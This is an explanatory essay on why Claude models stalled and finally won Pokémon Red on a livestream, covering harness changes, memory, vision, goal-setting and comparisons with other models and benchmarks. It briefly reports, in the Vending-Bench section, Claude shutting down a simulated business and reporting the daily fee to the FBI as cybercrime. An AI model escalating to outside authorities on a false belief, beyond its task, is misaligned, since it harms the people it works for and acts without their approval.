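### Boulders in Victory Road

Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road after between 199,000 and 230,000 steps, where the lower figure is the sum of the earlier stages. The player can push the boulders there but can't pull them, so a careless push can leave one stuck against a wall. Opus 4.5 apparently couldn't identify the floor switches and pushed the boulders without knowing where they had to go. Two weeks after Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road, Opus 4.6 came out and Hershey restarted the game.

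Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, roughly a seventh of what Opus 4.5 had needed. Opus 4.5 had taken about that many just to reach Silph Co. Nobody has explained how Opus 4.6 found the Card Key or got through the Mansion. It may have kept better notes, or it may have picked up the key the first time it saw it, which would have saved 50,000 steps without any improvement in memory.

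In Victory Road, Opus 4.6 solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Each later puzzle had more possibilities, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

A perfect record of failed attempts would have cut the average search for a switch by about half. In a puzzle where the switch could be on any of 40 tiles, a number chosen only for illustration, Claude would need 20.5 attempts on average if it remembered every tile it had tried and never repeated one. It would need 40 if it forgot everything and picked a tile at random each time. Recognising the switch would leave only one tile to target, although Claude would still have to work out how to push the boulder there.

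Viewers disagree about whether Claude could see the switch. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could. A commenter there remembers that Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5 too, noticed that the tile looked different but took surprisingly little interest in it. Opus 4.6 often assumed the tile was an item, and it tended to ignore items. At other times it dismissed the tile as "floor decoration."

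The commenter's version is more convincing for Opus 4.6, because the main text's author didn't follow that run closely and the commenter gives specific examples. Sometimes Claude got a boulder onto the switch by trial and error, but occasionally it first said that the tile looked unusual and might be a switch, and then pushed the boulder there on purpose. It couldn't have done this without seeing the tile.

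Claude sometimes thought of finding the switch before moving any boulders. Then it would notice a ladder or another passage, get distracted, and go back to testing random positions or bumping into walls in search of invisible doors. The commenter therefore saw this mostly as a failure of reasoning and strategy, made worse by poor visual memory. A child who has reached this point in the game has seen hundreds of items and remembers what they look like. Claude had lost the earlier screenshots, so it had to decide each time whether the strange tile was an item.

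Claude once got around this problem by writing down what the switch looked like. In the puzzles that followed, it could compare the tiles on the screen with its description instead of guessing what each one was for. This was the note it later deleted while tidying its memory files.

Without the note, Claude could still notice the tile, but it had no written record that a tile with that appearance was a switch, so it had to repeat the difficult work of figuring that out. This account comes from one commenter's memory, and the commenter isn't certain about every detail. No copy of the deleted note has appeared, and no one has recorded how many puzzles Claude solved with it.

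### How DIG threw away progress

Claude could also undo its progress with DIG, a move that takes the player out of a cave immediately. A person might use it to avoid the walk back after finishing a cave, but Claude used it when it was confused, as 3.7 Sonnet had done more than a hundred times in Mt. Moon.

Leaving a cave with DIG takes very little effort, but getting back can take a long time. In Mt. Moon, Claude had to find its way through the passages again. In Victory Road, leaving also reset the boulder puzzles, so Claude had to solve them again to get back to where it had been. The commenter who described the deleted note calls DIG "kryptonite" for the different Claudes, because they used it when they were desperate and then struggled to repeat what they had done.

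Poor memory could make Claude more likely to leave a cave with DIG, and could also make leaving a bigger setback. After a context reset, Claude might know that it was in a cave and had been stuck for a while, but not how close it was to the exit, so leaving would look like a sensible way to start over. DIG also changed the situation immediately and visibly, much like 3.7 Sonnet's deliberate blackouts, while another attempt at the puzzle might change nothing.

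Starting over can be the right decision if a boulder is stuck. If Claude has written down a complete solution, it loses only the time it takes to repeat the earlier puzzles. Another commenter under the account thought DIG would probably have been a waste of time for Opus 4.7, not a disaster, because that model kept good solutions and repeated them several times. Opus 4.6 would have been worse off after deleting its description of the switch. Nobody has counted how often Opus 4.6 dug its way out of Victory Road, so we don't know how much of its months there it lost to DIG.

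## Why did Opus 4.7 finish the game, and how much was the harness?

Claude Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road, where Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had stopped, mainly because it recognised the floor switches that the boulders have to cover. It also played with a changed harness, which let it do more in each step and look back at old screenshots. No one is known to have run an older model on that harness, so nobody can say exactly how much the harness contributed.

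The run took 325 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a LessWrong thread with updates on several Pokémon projects. That is about twelve times as long as an average player needs. The number of steps is less certain. *Hurtling through 2026* gives about 112,000, or 345 an hour, which is more than twice Opus 4.5's pace. Opus 4.5 spent the same number of steps in the Cinnabar Mansion, so the essay's figure may be Opus 4.5's, used by mistake. At Opus 4.5's pace, the run would have taken about 52,000 steps.

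### The boulders and the last battles

Opus 4.6 often pushed boulders around without knowing where they had to go. Opus 4.7 could pick out the switch on the screen and work out how to get a boulder there, but it was still slow. In one puzzle, its notes and stored screenshots both placed the switch to the left, yet according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.7 took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

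In Victory Road, Opus 4.7 had to work out each boulder puzzle for itself the first time, but after that its notes helped. A commenter under the same account says that it wrote down good solutions and used them to solve each puzzle again several times, although it didn't need to. Unlike the notes on the Cinnabar Mansion's switches, these stayed correct, because the boulders return to the same places whenever the puzzle resets.

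After the cave, Claude faced the Elite Four and the champion, a rival called Blue. It needed a couple of attempts and lost one in a close battle against Blue. Before trying again, it bought healing items and revives, which bring back a Pokémon that has fainted. In the final battle, it used a revive on its Ivysaur. Viewers were impressed because earlier models had rarely prepared for anything beyond the next task.

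### Why viewers credit vision first

Opus 4.7 could see several things that had held up earlier models. It saw the switches in Victory Road and the small trees that block the way to places like Erika's Gym, though it didn't always realise it could cut the trees down. With the new zoom tool, it could also tell which way the arrows pointed in the Team Rocket Hideout. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* also describes the model's vision as substantially better and able to handle higher-resolution images. But a Game Boy screen is 160 by 144 pixels, so a higher resolution limit would help only if the harness enlarged the picture.

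The viewers credit a series of smaller improvements rather than a big leap in intelligence, with better vision happening to remove the last obstacle. Opus 4.6 had already reached that obstacle quickly, so this is a reasonable reading. But one commenter remembers Opus 4.6 noticing the switch tile and dismissing it as decoration, which suggests that reasoning explains more of the difference. Both could be true, since a model that sees a tile more clearly is less likely to mistake it for something else.

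Opus 4.7 also improved in other ways. It understood that walking in front of a trainer starts a fight, and could avoid trainers when they were on the screen. It was less likely to see what it was looking for when it wasn't there, and it seemed to notice failing approaches sooner than Opus 4.5. Viewers found this last change hard to measure, and thought Opus 4.7 was, if anything, a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

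Opus 4.7 still made odd mistakes. In Silph Co. it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

### A discarded item and some unnecessary trips

Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its Pokémon learned DIG, the move that earlier models had used to leave caves when they were confused. When it picked up the item that teaches DIG, none of the six Pokémon in its full party could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. It therefore couldn't dig its way out of Victory Road, which would have reset the puzzles it had solved there.

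But Opus 4.7 lost time because it tended to leave dungeons when it ran into difficulty. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash. A human player needs that ability to see the walls, but the harness already marked the tiles where Claude could walk. A commenter who followed the run thought Claude had no more trouble in the tunnel than earlier models and should have carried on.

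The same commenter looked at the raw step data and found that Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to complete tasks elsewhere, and then came back to finish it. It could have finished many of these dungeons in one visit, so the extra travel was wasted. Each time it returned, Claude also had to pick up an unfinished task from its notes.

Leaving was useful when Claude had misunderstood something, as it had with the door in Silph Co. Opus 4.5 also found the tree at Erika's Gym only after going away. A model can't easily tell whether it should leave and look again later or keep trying, and Opus 4.7 often left when continuing would have worked.

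### What Hershey added and removed

The harness changed throughout the project, and Hershey sometimes made the game easier in one respect and harder in another. He published lists of changes for some of the models. Joshua Levine, a commenter on LessWrong, quotes part of the list for Opus 4.5, and viewers have described other changes. Several changes can be dated only by which model was playing at the time.

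| When | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Any number of note files replaced the fixed knowledge base | More room for notes, but more ways to lose them |
| May 2025, Opus 4 | A single memory file, supplied by the harness | Less for the model to organise |
| Late November 2025, Opus 4.5 | The navigator could cross water and use side entrances to gates; it avoided tiles that spin or teleport the player | Help |
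| Late November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Hershey removed a number of prompts tailored to the game | Less help |
| By May 2026; exact dates not recorded | Hershey removed the critic, some visual hints and some general advice | Less help |
| By May 2026; exact dates not recorded | He relaxed limits on memory files and button presses | More freedom, with more room for mistakes |
| Spring 2026, Opus 4.7 | Tools for zooming in and for storing screenshots | Help |
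| Spring 2026, Opus 4.7 | Claude could press A several times in one step during conversations and in menus | Help, with some new mistakes |

The zoom tool lets Claude enlarge part of the screen. This adds no information to the picture, but models often notice details better that way. Hershey probably added it with the switches in Victory Road in mind. Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming, and it didn't use the tool much in the parts of the game that mattered most.

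The screenshot tool let Claude carry a picture across a context reset, which it had never been able to do on the stream. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it mistook the building for a shop. Shops have blue roofs in later Pokémon games, and in the coloured version of *Red* used on the stream, all the roofs in Cerulean are blue. When Claude found the real shop, it checked its stored screenshots and concluded that the earlier building, with "Poké" on its sign, was probably the Center. 3.7 Sonnet had written a false note about a house in the same city, and after a reset it would have had no picture to check the note against. Even so, the viewers don't consider the stored screenshots decisive in their account.

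One commenter thought the extra A presses mattered more. Wild Pokémon constantly interrupt the player in Victory Road, and running away from each one takes several presses. As an invented example, if an escape took four steps under the old rule and one under the new, five encounters would take 5 steps instead of 20. With a reset every 30 steps, as in the first harness, Claude would then have 25 steps for the puzzle instead of 10 before it had to rely on its summary. Nobody has published the reset interval for Opus 4.7, so the real gain could be smaller.

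The removals make it harder to attribute the win to extra help. Opus 4.7 had no critic to point out when it was going in circles, and its instructions contained less advice. But removing help doesn't always make the game harder. The critic had sometimes endorsed false beliefs, and some of the old advice may have been wrong for a newer model.

### Why step counts mislead

A model that presses more buttons in each step needs fewer steps. One commenter believes Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Hershey presumably allowed longer button sequences because the new model could handle them. Older models might have made longer mistakes if they had been allowed the same sequences.

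Models also differ in how many buttons they press at a time, even under the same instructions. Hu told every model in his harness to use sequences of one to five presses. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses, while Opus 4.8 never used more than three in earlier informal runs. A small model running on Hu's own computer pressed a single button 60 percent of the time and occasionally sent more than a dozen. Comparing the models' step counts would partly measure how many buttons each one pressed at a time.

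Another problem is that a chart listing the places in a fixed order shows smooth progress even if the model kept going back and forth between them. This matters most for Opus 4.7, because it switched tasks so often.

Frames are a fairer measure, because the game produces about 60 of these still images a second, however many button presses the model puts into one step. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) used frames to compare four newer models in *Pokémon Blue*. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge after 160,021 frames (about 45 minutes of game time), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 (about 79 minutes) and xAI's Grok 4.6 after 477,140 (about 133 minutes). A benchmark that recorded only whether a model won the badge would have scored these three the same. The human record is about 11 minutes. The fourth model, Kimi K3, didn't get far past the opening.

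Frames would make the Claude runs easier to compare, but they wouldn't separate the model's effect from the harness's. To do that, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 and 4.7 several times each from the same saved game, with both the old harness and the new one. When readers asked whether older models had tried the new harness, the reply under the viewers' account was that nobody knows how they would do and that full runs are too long and expensive for rigorous tests. Starting at the entrance to Victory Road would avoid most of that time and expense.

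### What a stronger harness can supply

Other companies' models finished Pokémon games long before Claude did, with more help. These figures give a rough idea of the difference.

| Model | Game | Harness | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | Map, helpers and detailed instructions | 106,505 | 813 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | A more developed version of the same | 36,801 | 406 |
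| o3 | *Red* | Advanced, built for this model | About 18,000 | 388 |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | Fairly small, but with a map | 9,454 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | *Red* | Hershey's | About 54,000, still without a fourth badge | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | Hershey's, with later changes | Uncertain | 325 |

OpenAI's o3 finished the game in about the same time that Opus 4 spent without reaching its fourth badge. *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* says Opus 4 could very likely have finished too with an advanced harness, but this is a guess because nobody tried it. Gemini's second run took half as long as its first, but both the model and the harness had changed. No one has run all these models on the same harness, partly because each stream's developer has free use of only one company's models.

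The most important aid was probably the minimap in Zhang's harness, which showed Gemini where it had not yet been. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no such record in Mt. Moon.

Gemini's reliance on the map became clearer after its first win, when the stream continued and Gemini went back to Mt. Moon and got lost. It had explored the cave before, so the map had no blank areas left to draw it towards the exit. Apparently Gemini had used the map mainly to find unexplored ground and was much worse at using it to follow a known route.

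*Research Notes* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison with Claude. The experimenter ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the same simplified harness, changing only the input format to suit each model. On that harness, Gemini's lead over Claude largely disappeared. He wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better, and thought any advantage might be due to its seeing one tree that Claude couldn't.

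All three models depended heavily on information the harness gave them about the screen. Without coloured squares marking where they could walk, they spent much of their time trying to go through walls. They also needed a line of text naming the current town, or they would invent a location and act on it. Even with that line, they sometimes argued that it must be wrong, until he warned them sternly that it came directly from the game's memory.

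Letting the models draw their own maps didn't work. Their text maps had inconsistent coordinates and often pointed the wrong way. Giving the models accurate data from the game instead of a screenshot didn't fix this.

On this harness, o3 once spent 800 steps and about $100 treating something else as a Pokémon Center. It later finished *Red* with the advanced harness. The short tests and the full run differ in too many ways to measure the harness's effect, but o3 is the clearest case of one model doing badly with little help and finishing the game with a lot.

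Karten, Grigsby and colleagues set up a competition, described in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2026), partly because such comparisons had become impossible. They ask, for example, whether Gemini 3 Pro's win in 173 hours was better than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. More than 100 teams competed in its two tracks in 2025. One track required models to reach and beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*, which took average human players 82 minutes. No leading model made more than trivial progress on this task without a sophisticated harness.

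That result is already out of date, because a newer Gemini model finished *Blue* about two months before Opus 4.7's win with a harness comparable to Claude's. Gemini had no minimap, no ready-made helpers for finding paths or solving boulder puzzles, and no advance data on where it could walk. But it could write its own pathfinding programs, which Claude couldn't do on the stream, so the two harnesses weren't quite equal.

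### Instructions about notes are part of the harness

A few sentences in a harness's instructions can also affect a model's memory. Hu tested this by having Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, play *FireRed* twice for up to 2,000 turns. In the first run, the model had instructions to keep its notes compact, record a given list of things, and update its notes whenever something important changed. In the second, it could organise its notes as it liked within about 1,000 tokens, and the instructions warned that it would forget anything it left out of a new version.

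In the first run, the model rewrote its notes 160 times, at about 700 characters each. In the second, it rewrote them 69 times, at about 2,000 characters each. It could have dropped something each time. If a line had, say, a 99 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it would survive all 160 about 20 percent of the time and all 69 about half the time.

In the first run, Kimi K3 delivered Oak's Parcel and recorded this in its notes. Sixteen minutes later, a rewrite of the notes dropped that line and restored the old goal of fetching the parcel. After the next summaries had replaced the history, only the notes were left, and they listed the errand as open. The model walked back to do it again and lost roughly 470 turns.

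In the second run, it marked the errand as done and moved on. It also began labeling some entries as verified or unverified, which earlier Claude models had often failed to do. But it wrote down that some roadside trees were steps it could climb, called this "hard-won", and didn't correct it when the screen showed otherwise. The longer notes also raised the cost of the run by 38 percent, from $16.60 to $22.85.

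Hu cautions that one run on each side proves little, especially since the model chose a different first Pokémon. But the instructions could plausibly explain much of the difference in the notes, because the model was told to make frequent, short updates in one run and could decide for itself in the other. Hershey also changed his instructions and memory system several times, so some of what looks like better note-taking in later Claude models may be due to his changes.

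### Fable 5 plays from screenshots

There is no known published account of a new run on the Twitch channel since May 2026. Anthropic's next Pokémon result came from outside the stream in June 2026, when it announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* "with a minimal, vision-only harness". The model had no map, navigator or text about the state of the game, all of which Anthropic said earlier models had needed in some form.

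Fable 5's run of *FireRed* took just over 50 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, about an hour less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took with a much stronger harness. An average person needs about 30 hours. If the 50-hour figure is right, Fable 5 played more than six times as fast as Opus 4.7 had played *Red*, with less help. The two games share a region and a plot, but *FireRed* has more detailed graphics, which may make the screen easier to read.

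Anthropic didn't publish the code, step count, cost, number of attempts or a complete recording. It released two short edited videos and soon took one down. A "vision-only" setup can still include notes, and Fable 5 must have had some way to carry information forward over a full game, but Anthropic hasn't described it.

Hu built his screenshot-only harness to test this claim. It reset the context every 20 turns, and the game kept running while the model was thinking. Hu used a Chinese fan translation because that was the copy he had. He had looked at nine well-known public harnesses beforehand, and only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

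Fable 5 won the first badge at turn 1,785, after Hu had spent $65.40. At the 2,000-turn limit, it was on the road to Mt. Moon with three Pokémon. It had gone through about 100 context resets in under seven hours.

This supports Anthropic's claim for the early game. Hu considers the rest of the game a question of budget, but his single run stopped just before the first cave that had trapped earlier models. It included none of the boulder puzzles, switches or large buildings where Claude had lost most of its time.

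### Knowledge that needs no notes

Hu was ready to report a simple success until he read the model's reasoning. The early note about Oak's Parcel was one of several signs that Fable 5 had prior knowledge of the game. On a later road, it recognised an ordinary trainer from a line of dialogue about shorts and tried to remember which Pokémon he had. It also used the English names of towns and characters throughout, although the game showed them in Chinese.

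Such knowledge survives every context reset without taking up space in the notes. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Gemini got much further in its first run on *Blue* than an early Claude did, simply because it knew that a tree on the east side of Cerulean City blocks the way out. Later Claude models knew this too, along with the rough locations of dungeon exits and important items. They seemed to know little about how to solve individual puzzles, which may be why the puzzles took them so long.

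Hu tried the same model and harness on a Chinese version of *Crystal*, which is set in a different region. In 763 turns, with three fresh starts, Fable 5 never got across Route 29, the first road. It explored the road sensibly and recorded its failures, but couldn't find the way through. In *FireRed*, it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu concludes that the model's ease in *FireRed* came more from detailed knowledge of the game than from good vision.

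The contrast is striking, but the two roads may not be equally hard to read, and one difficult stretch of terrain can stop a model for a long time. GPT-5.1 had finished *Crystal* in 108 hours, so a model with a map can finish the game even if it is unfamiliar with the region.

A model could also have learned from earlier AI runs. Commenters asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after all the publicity, and one replied that its gradual improvement gave no reason to think so. For Fable 5, *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* reports the first grounds for suspecting that the training data included records of earlier runs, based on an analysis of the two videos, but says the evidence is too thin to decide either way. If the data did include them, Fable 5 may have started the game with some of the information that earlier models had to discover by playing.

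## Was memory the main obstacle?

Poor memory explains only some of Claude's stalls. Viewers of the stream have offered three other explanations: Claude misread the screen, didn't reconsider its goals, and never got bored. Most stalls fit more than one explanation, so it helps to ask, for each weakness, which stalls would have ended sooner if Anthropic had fixed only that one.

The eventual win doesn't show whether memory was the main obstacle, because *on getting unstuck* describes Claude as getting steadily better at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision at the same time. In the Ars Technica interview that Guild of Scientific Troubadours quotes, Hershey also mentioned both Claude's trouble keeping track of things and its poor understanding of the screen. He told Engadget that 3.7 Sonnet had improved by spending "less time stuck on assumptions," while earlier models would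 act on a wrong guess more or less forever. He added that he might not yet understand everything that would make the next model good.

### A player who lives by notes

Lukas Gloor, commenting under Bradshaw's post, thought memory was the biggest hurdle. He compared Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who forgets whatever he hasn't written down, and thought it did fairly well given that limitation. A viewer who later wrote about Opus 4.5 made a similar comparison, to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones and has to follow his own life through notes.

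The amnesia analogy fits Claude well. Its training supplies the old memories, and it can follow events until the next context reset. But people with amnesia can often still learn skills through practice, while Claude's weights stay the same however long it plays. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper which argues that language models in general have no mechanism for accumulating and refining knowledge over a long interaction. On this view, even good notes are a poor substitute, because they record conclusions without the experience behind them.

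The evidence that memory was the main obstacle is mixed. If it was, Claude should have done badly when it needed information from before the last reset, and well when a note could supply it. Mt. Moon fits, since thirty steps often didn't cover one lap of the cave. So does the Safari Zone, where the paths never change and Opus 4.5's notes still worked more than 112,000 steps later. But the tree at Erika's Gym was on the screen while Claude searched for a way in, so Claude didn't need to remember it. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept testing the eastern barrier after writing down that there was no way through.

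Carl Feynman, another commenter, had a broader idea of memory. He thought Claude lacked the skill of managing what it stored, which includes dropping minor details and noticing when a stored conclusion is wrong. By that definition, the false notes about Mt. Moon and the Cinnabar Mansion were memory failures too. But more storage wouldn't have helped with those, and noticing such errors is close to what other viewers called planning.

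### Misreading the screen

Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model playing a game must first understand what it is looking at: "What do these pixels mean?" Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* also points to vision, reporting that Claude handled the text of the battles well and had trouble mainly with the game's images.

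The argument that vision was the main obstacle is strong because Claude's notes depended on what it saw. If it wrote down a misreading, a better memory would only have kept the error for longer. We would then expect Claude to stall wherever it had to recognise something, and it did stall at the tree, the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout and the switches in Victory Road. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and got through. At 230,000 steps, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* still described Opus 4.5's vision as "pretty bad" and a genuine problem.

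*Gemini 2.5* reports that Joel Zhang removed all images from Gemini's input for one part of the game, and the model played about as well as before. His harness already described the screen in text, using data from the game's memory. Gemini hardly needed to see, yet it still searched for many hours for an item that wasn't in the game. Vision was still important for Claude, which had much less of that text, but fixing it would have left Claude with some of the same problems.

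For example, before the blackouts in Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read "Route 4" correctly and was wrong only about which end of the route it was on.

### Goals that Claude didn't reconsider

Bradshaw and the friend he quotes blamed weak executive function, the ability to set goals, rank them and switch between them. The friend noticed that Claude could train its Pokémon or move forward, but couldn't do both. It would fight a little when its team was healthy, then forget about training as soon as the team got hurt. It also never seemed to decide that it was too weak to get through, and then gain a few levels before leaving.

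His best evidence was that even with the better memory system of March 2025, Claude deleted its files on goals it hadn't reached. He concluded that no memory system could make up for this.

Sam Marks disagreed in the comments. He wanted to separate memory, vision and executive function. He guessed that Claude's executive function might be as good as a person's or better, but thought its visual memory was worse than a six-year-old's. If he is right, many of Claude's decisions looked foolish only because it had forgotten the relevant screens. A commenter called Dana thought Claude planned decently from a clean context and got worse as the context filled up, and suggested giving battles, navigation and long-term planning a separate context each. If Dana is right, frequent resets partly helped Claude.

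Gemini had a related problem that *Gemini 2.5* calls a "topological trap," where the goal looks close but the only route to it starts by leading away. In one room of the Team Rocket Hideout, for example, an item and the right staircase lie to the south, but the player has to go the long way round. Gemini struggled there when it played move by move. A second copy of the model, given the whole puzzle at once, could solve it in one attempt as long as its input wasn't too long. So the model could do the reasoning, but didn't do it while playing. Claude made a similar mistake in Mt. Moon when it kept choosing the nearer dead end.

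Neither model had much trouble sticking to a goal. Gemini lost to the second gym leader in one run, then spent over 24 hours raising two Pokémon by about 25 levels in total and won the rematch. Claude Opus 4 spent about as long on its errand to get Flash. The difficulty was giving up a goal that rested on a false belief, and that fits the blackouts in Mt. Moon better than forgetting does. It doesn't fit the tree at Erika's Gym quite as well, because Claude was right to look for a way into the gym but didn't notice the tree.

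Eva Lu compared the missing ability to what a child learns from losing with Pokémon that are too weak. The child gets upset and eventually learns to step back and reconsider. She expected that training could teach a model to do this, perhaps within a year. About fourteen months later, Opus 4.7 prepared for its rematch with the champion. Anthropic hasn't explained what in the model's training, if anything, led it to prepare.

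### Would boredom have helped?

MrCheeze blamed Claude's patience for its repeated trips to the eastern barrier. Boredom could help a player with a poor memory, because a person can get fed up with an obstacle without remembering each attempt to pass it.

The viewer who wrote about Opus 4.5 suspected that Claude was patient because it couldn't remember enough of its experiences to get bored. Claude kept going back to the barrier despite its note, which is some evidence against this.

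But models that acted impatiently didn't do better, because a player also needs a good idea of what to try next. When Gemini's team was low on health, it kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal or leave the cave immediately. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "agent panic" and reports that the model's reasoning got noticeably worse when it happened. The model could stop using its pathfinding tool for long stretches. Opus 4.6 used DIG in desperation, which undid puzzles it had already solved.

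Earlier Claude models also gave up more easily. According to Summify's machine-written summary of a hackathon talk by Hershey, they would ask for the game to be reset, while newer models were more persistent. Opus 4.5 succeeded in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion mostly by continuing to try.

### A long task without pictures

During the first stalls, viewers were already discussing a test that doesn't involve vision. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models run a simulated vending machine through text alone. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sets prices. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store notes in a scratchpad and two databases with no stated size limit. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and each model was supposed to complete five runs.

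Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, the best result of any model, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that failed, usually after the same small mistake. The model assumed on the morning of a delivery date that the goods had already arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock the machine. It only had to wait, but in one run Claude declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

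This resembles the blackouts in Mt. Moon, where Claude also built a long plan on one wrong belief. Poor vision can't have caused this failure, because the run had no images. Lack of urgency doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Claude had plenty of urgency and did worse because of it. Some pressure does seem useful, though. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, it sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

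To find out whether a full memory caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day the model stopped making sales.

| Model | Average day memory was full | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
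| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two dates is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns don't come from memory limits.

That claim is stronger than the data support. The correlation is low only because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. That model's average and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. The higher correlation doesn't prove the opposite either, because a model that does little each day will tend to reach both points later.

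The comparison was also designed to test whether models fail because their input keeps getting longer. If forgetting were the cause, failures should begin after the memory fills and old messages start to drop out. Seven of the nine models did stop selling after the day their memory filled.

The run with the FBI report lasted about 18 simulated days, while Claude's memory took 51 days to fill on average, so Claude had probably forgotten nothing when it went wrong. Claude also wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back, but writing them may have helped it think.

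These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor to the test, Vending-Bench 2, which covers a full simulated year. It also notes that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeds or fails, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. Anthropic's comparison on *Slay the Spire* isolates the effect of memory better, but the models could read most of that card game as text.

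### What a larger context window would have changed

The first harness reset the context well before the window was full, so a larger window would have changed nothing unless Hershey had also let the history grow longer before each reset.

If he had done that with a window of one million tokens, Claude could have looked back over about 330 steps, or an hour and 20 minutes of play, because the prompt in the first harness grew by about 3,000 tokens a step. Keeping the whole first crossing of Mt. Moon in the window would have required between 54 and 60 million tokens.

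Eighty minutes would still have covered several laps of the cave, so Claude could have seen that it had just come back from a dead end. In the Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 could more often have compared a barrier before and after pressing a switch. But the Card Key would have looked just as worthless to Claude. Claude would probably still have adopted the blackout strategy, because it misjudged where it was as soon as it woke up, when the battle it had lost may still have been in its context.

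With the extra history, Claude would also have had to read about 17.7 billion tokens over 35,000 steps, nine times as many as the same calculation gives for the first harness.

The models of 2025 probably also could not have made good use of a much longer context. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in more than a million tokens, but the report *Gemini 2.5* says that once the context grew well beyond 100,000, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this anecdotal and gives no counts. The observation is consistent with the model's scores on a test of picking out one of eight similar passages in a long text. It averaged 58.0 percent on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and scored 16.4 percent at one million.

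Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and it did worse with more. This evidence is weak because they did only five runs for each size, and results differed widely between runs. GPT-4o mini is also a small model, and newer models may handle long inputs much better.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a longer history could even have made exploration worse. It already preferred the places its notes mentioned most, and eighty minutes of visits to the same ladder would have added many more mentions of that ladder. Summify reports that in a hackathon talk, Hershey also favoured files over ever larger context windows.

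### Compared with whom?

Bradshaw wrote that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would, and contrasted its weeks of play with the average of 26 hours to finish the game. David Manheim called that number "absolutely bullshit," since it counts only keen players who finished, and he doubted that even half of players do. Bradshaw accepted the criticism but thought the comparison was still reasonable, because Claude was committed to finishing and knew a lot about the game. Manheim replied that the figure still leaves out people who tried hard and failed.

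Marks objected to Bradshaw's comparison with a six-year-old. When he was eight or nine, he couldn't get out of the first room in *Pokémon Red*, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also got stuck. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down, and so many children missed this that the remake made the carpet stick out. Another commenter, MondSemmel, added that adults who don't play video games often get stuck in the opening levels because they don't know the conventions. Marks later said he would have had little to complain about if Bradshaw had written "nine-year-old."

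These objections weaken the comparison of ages more than the explanation of the stalls. People get stuck on trivial obstacles too, so a stall isn't by itself evidence of a defect unique to language models. The difference is how long the stall lasts. A commenter called williawa remembered playing games as a child in a language he couldn't read and misunderstanding what the items did. But after failing about five times in similar ways, he would start to suspect something was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet blacked out on purpose at least eight times in a row and considered each blackout a success.

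Bradshaw's friend had also claimed that random button presses could finish the game and might be better at getting through mazes. Commenters pointed out that this would take an absurdly long time, and Bradshaw withdrew the claim. Claude was therefore far better than chance but slower than the people who report their times, which is a very wide range. One commenter wished for a stream of a six-year-old playing without help, but nobody is known to have made one.
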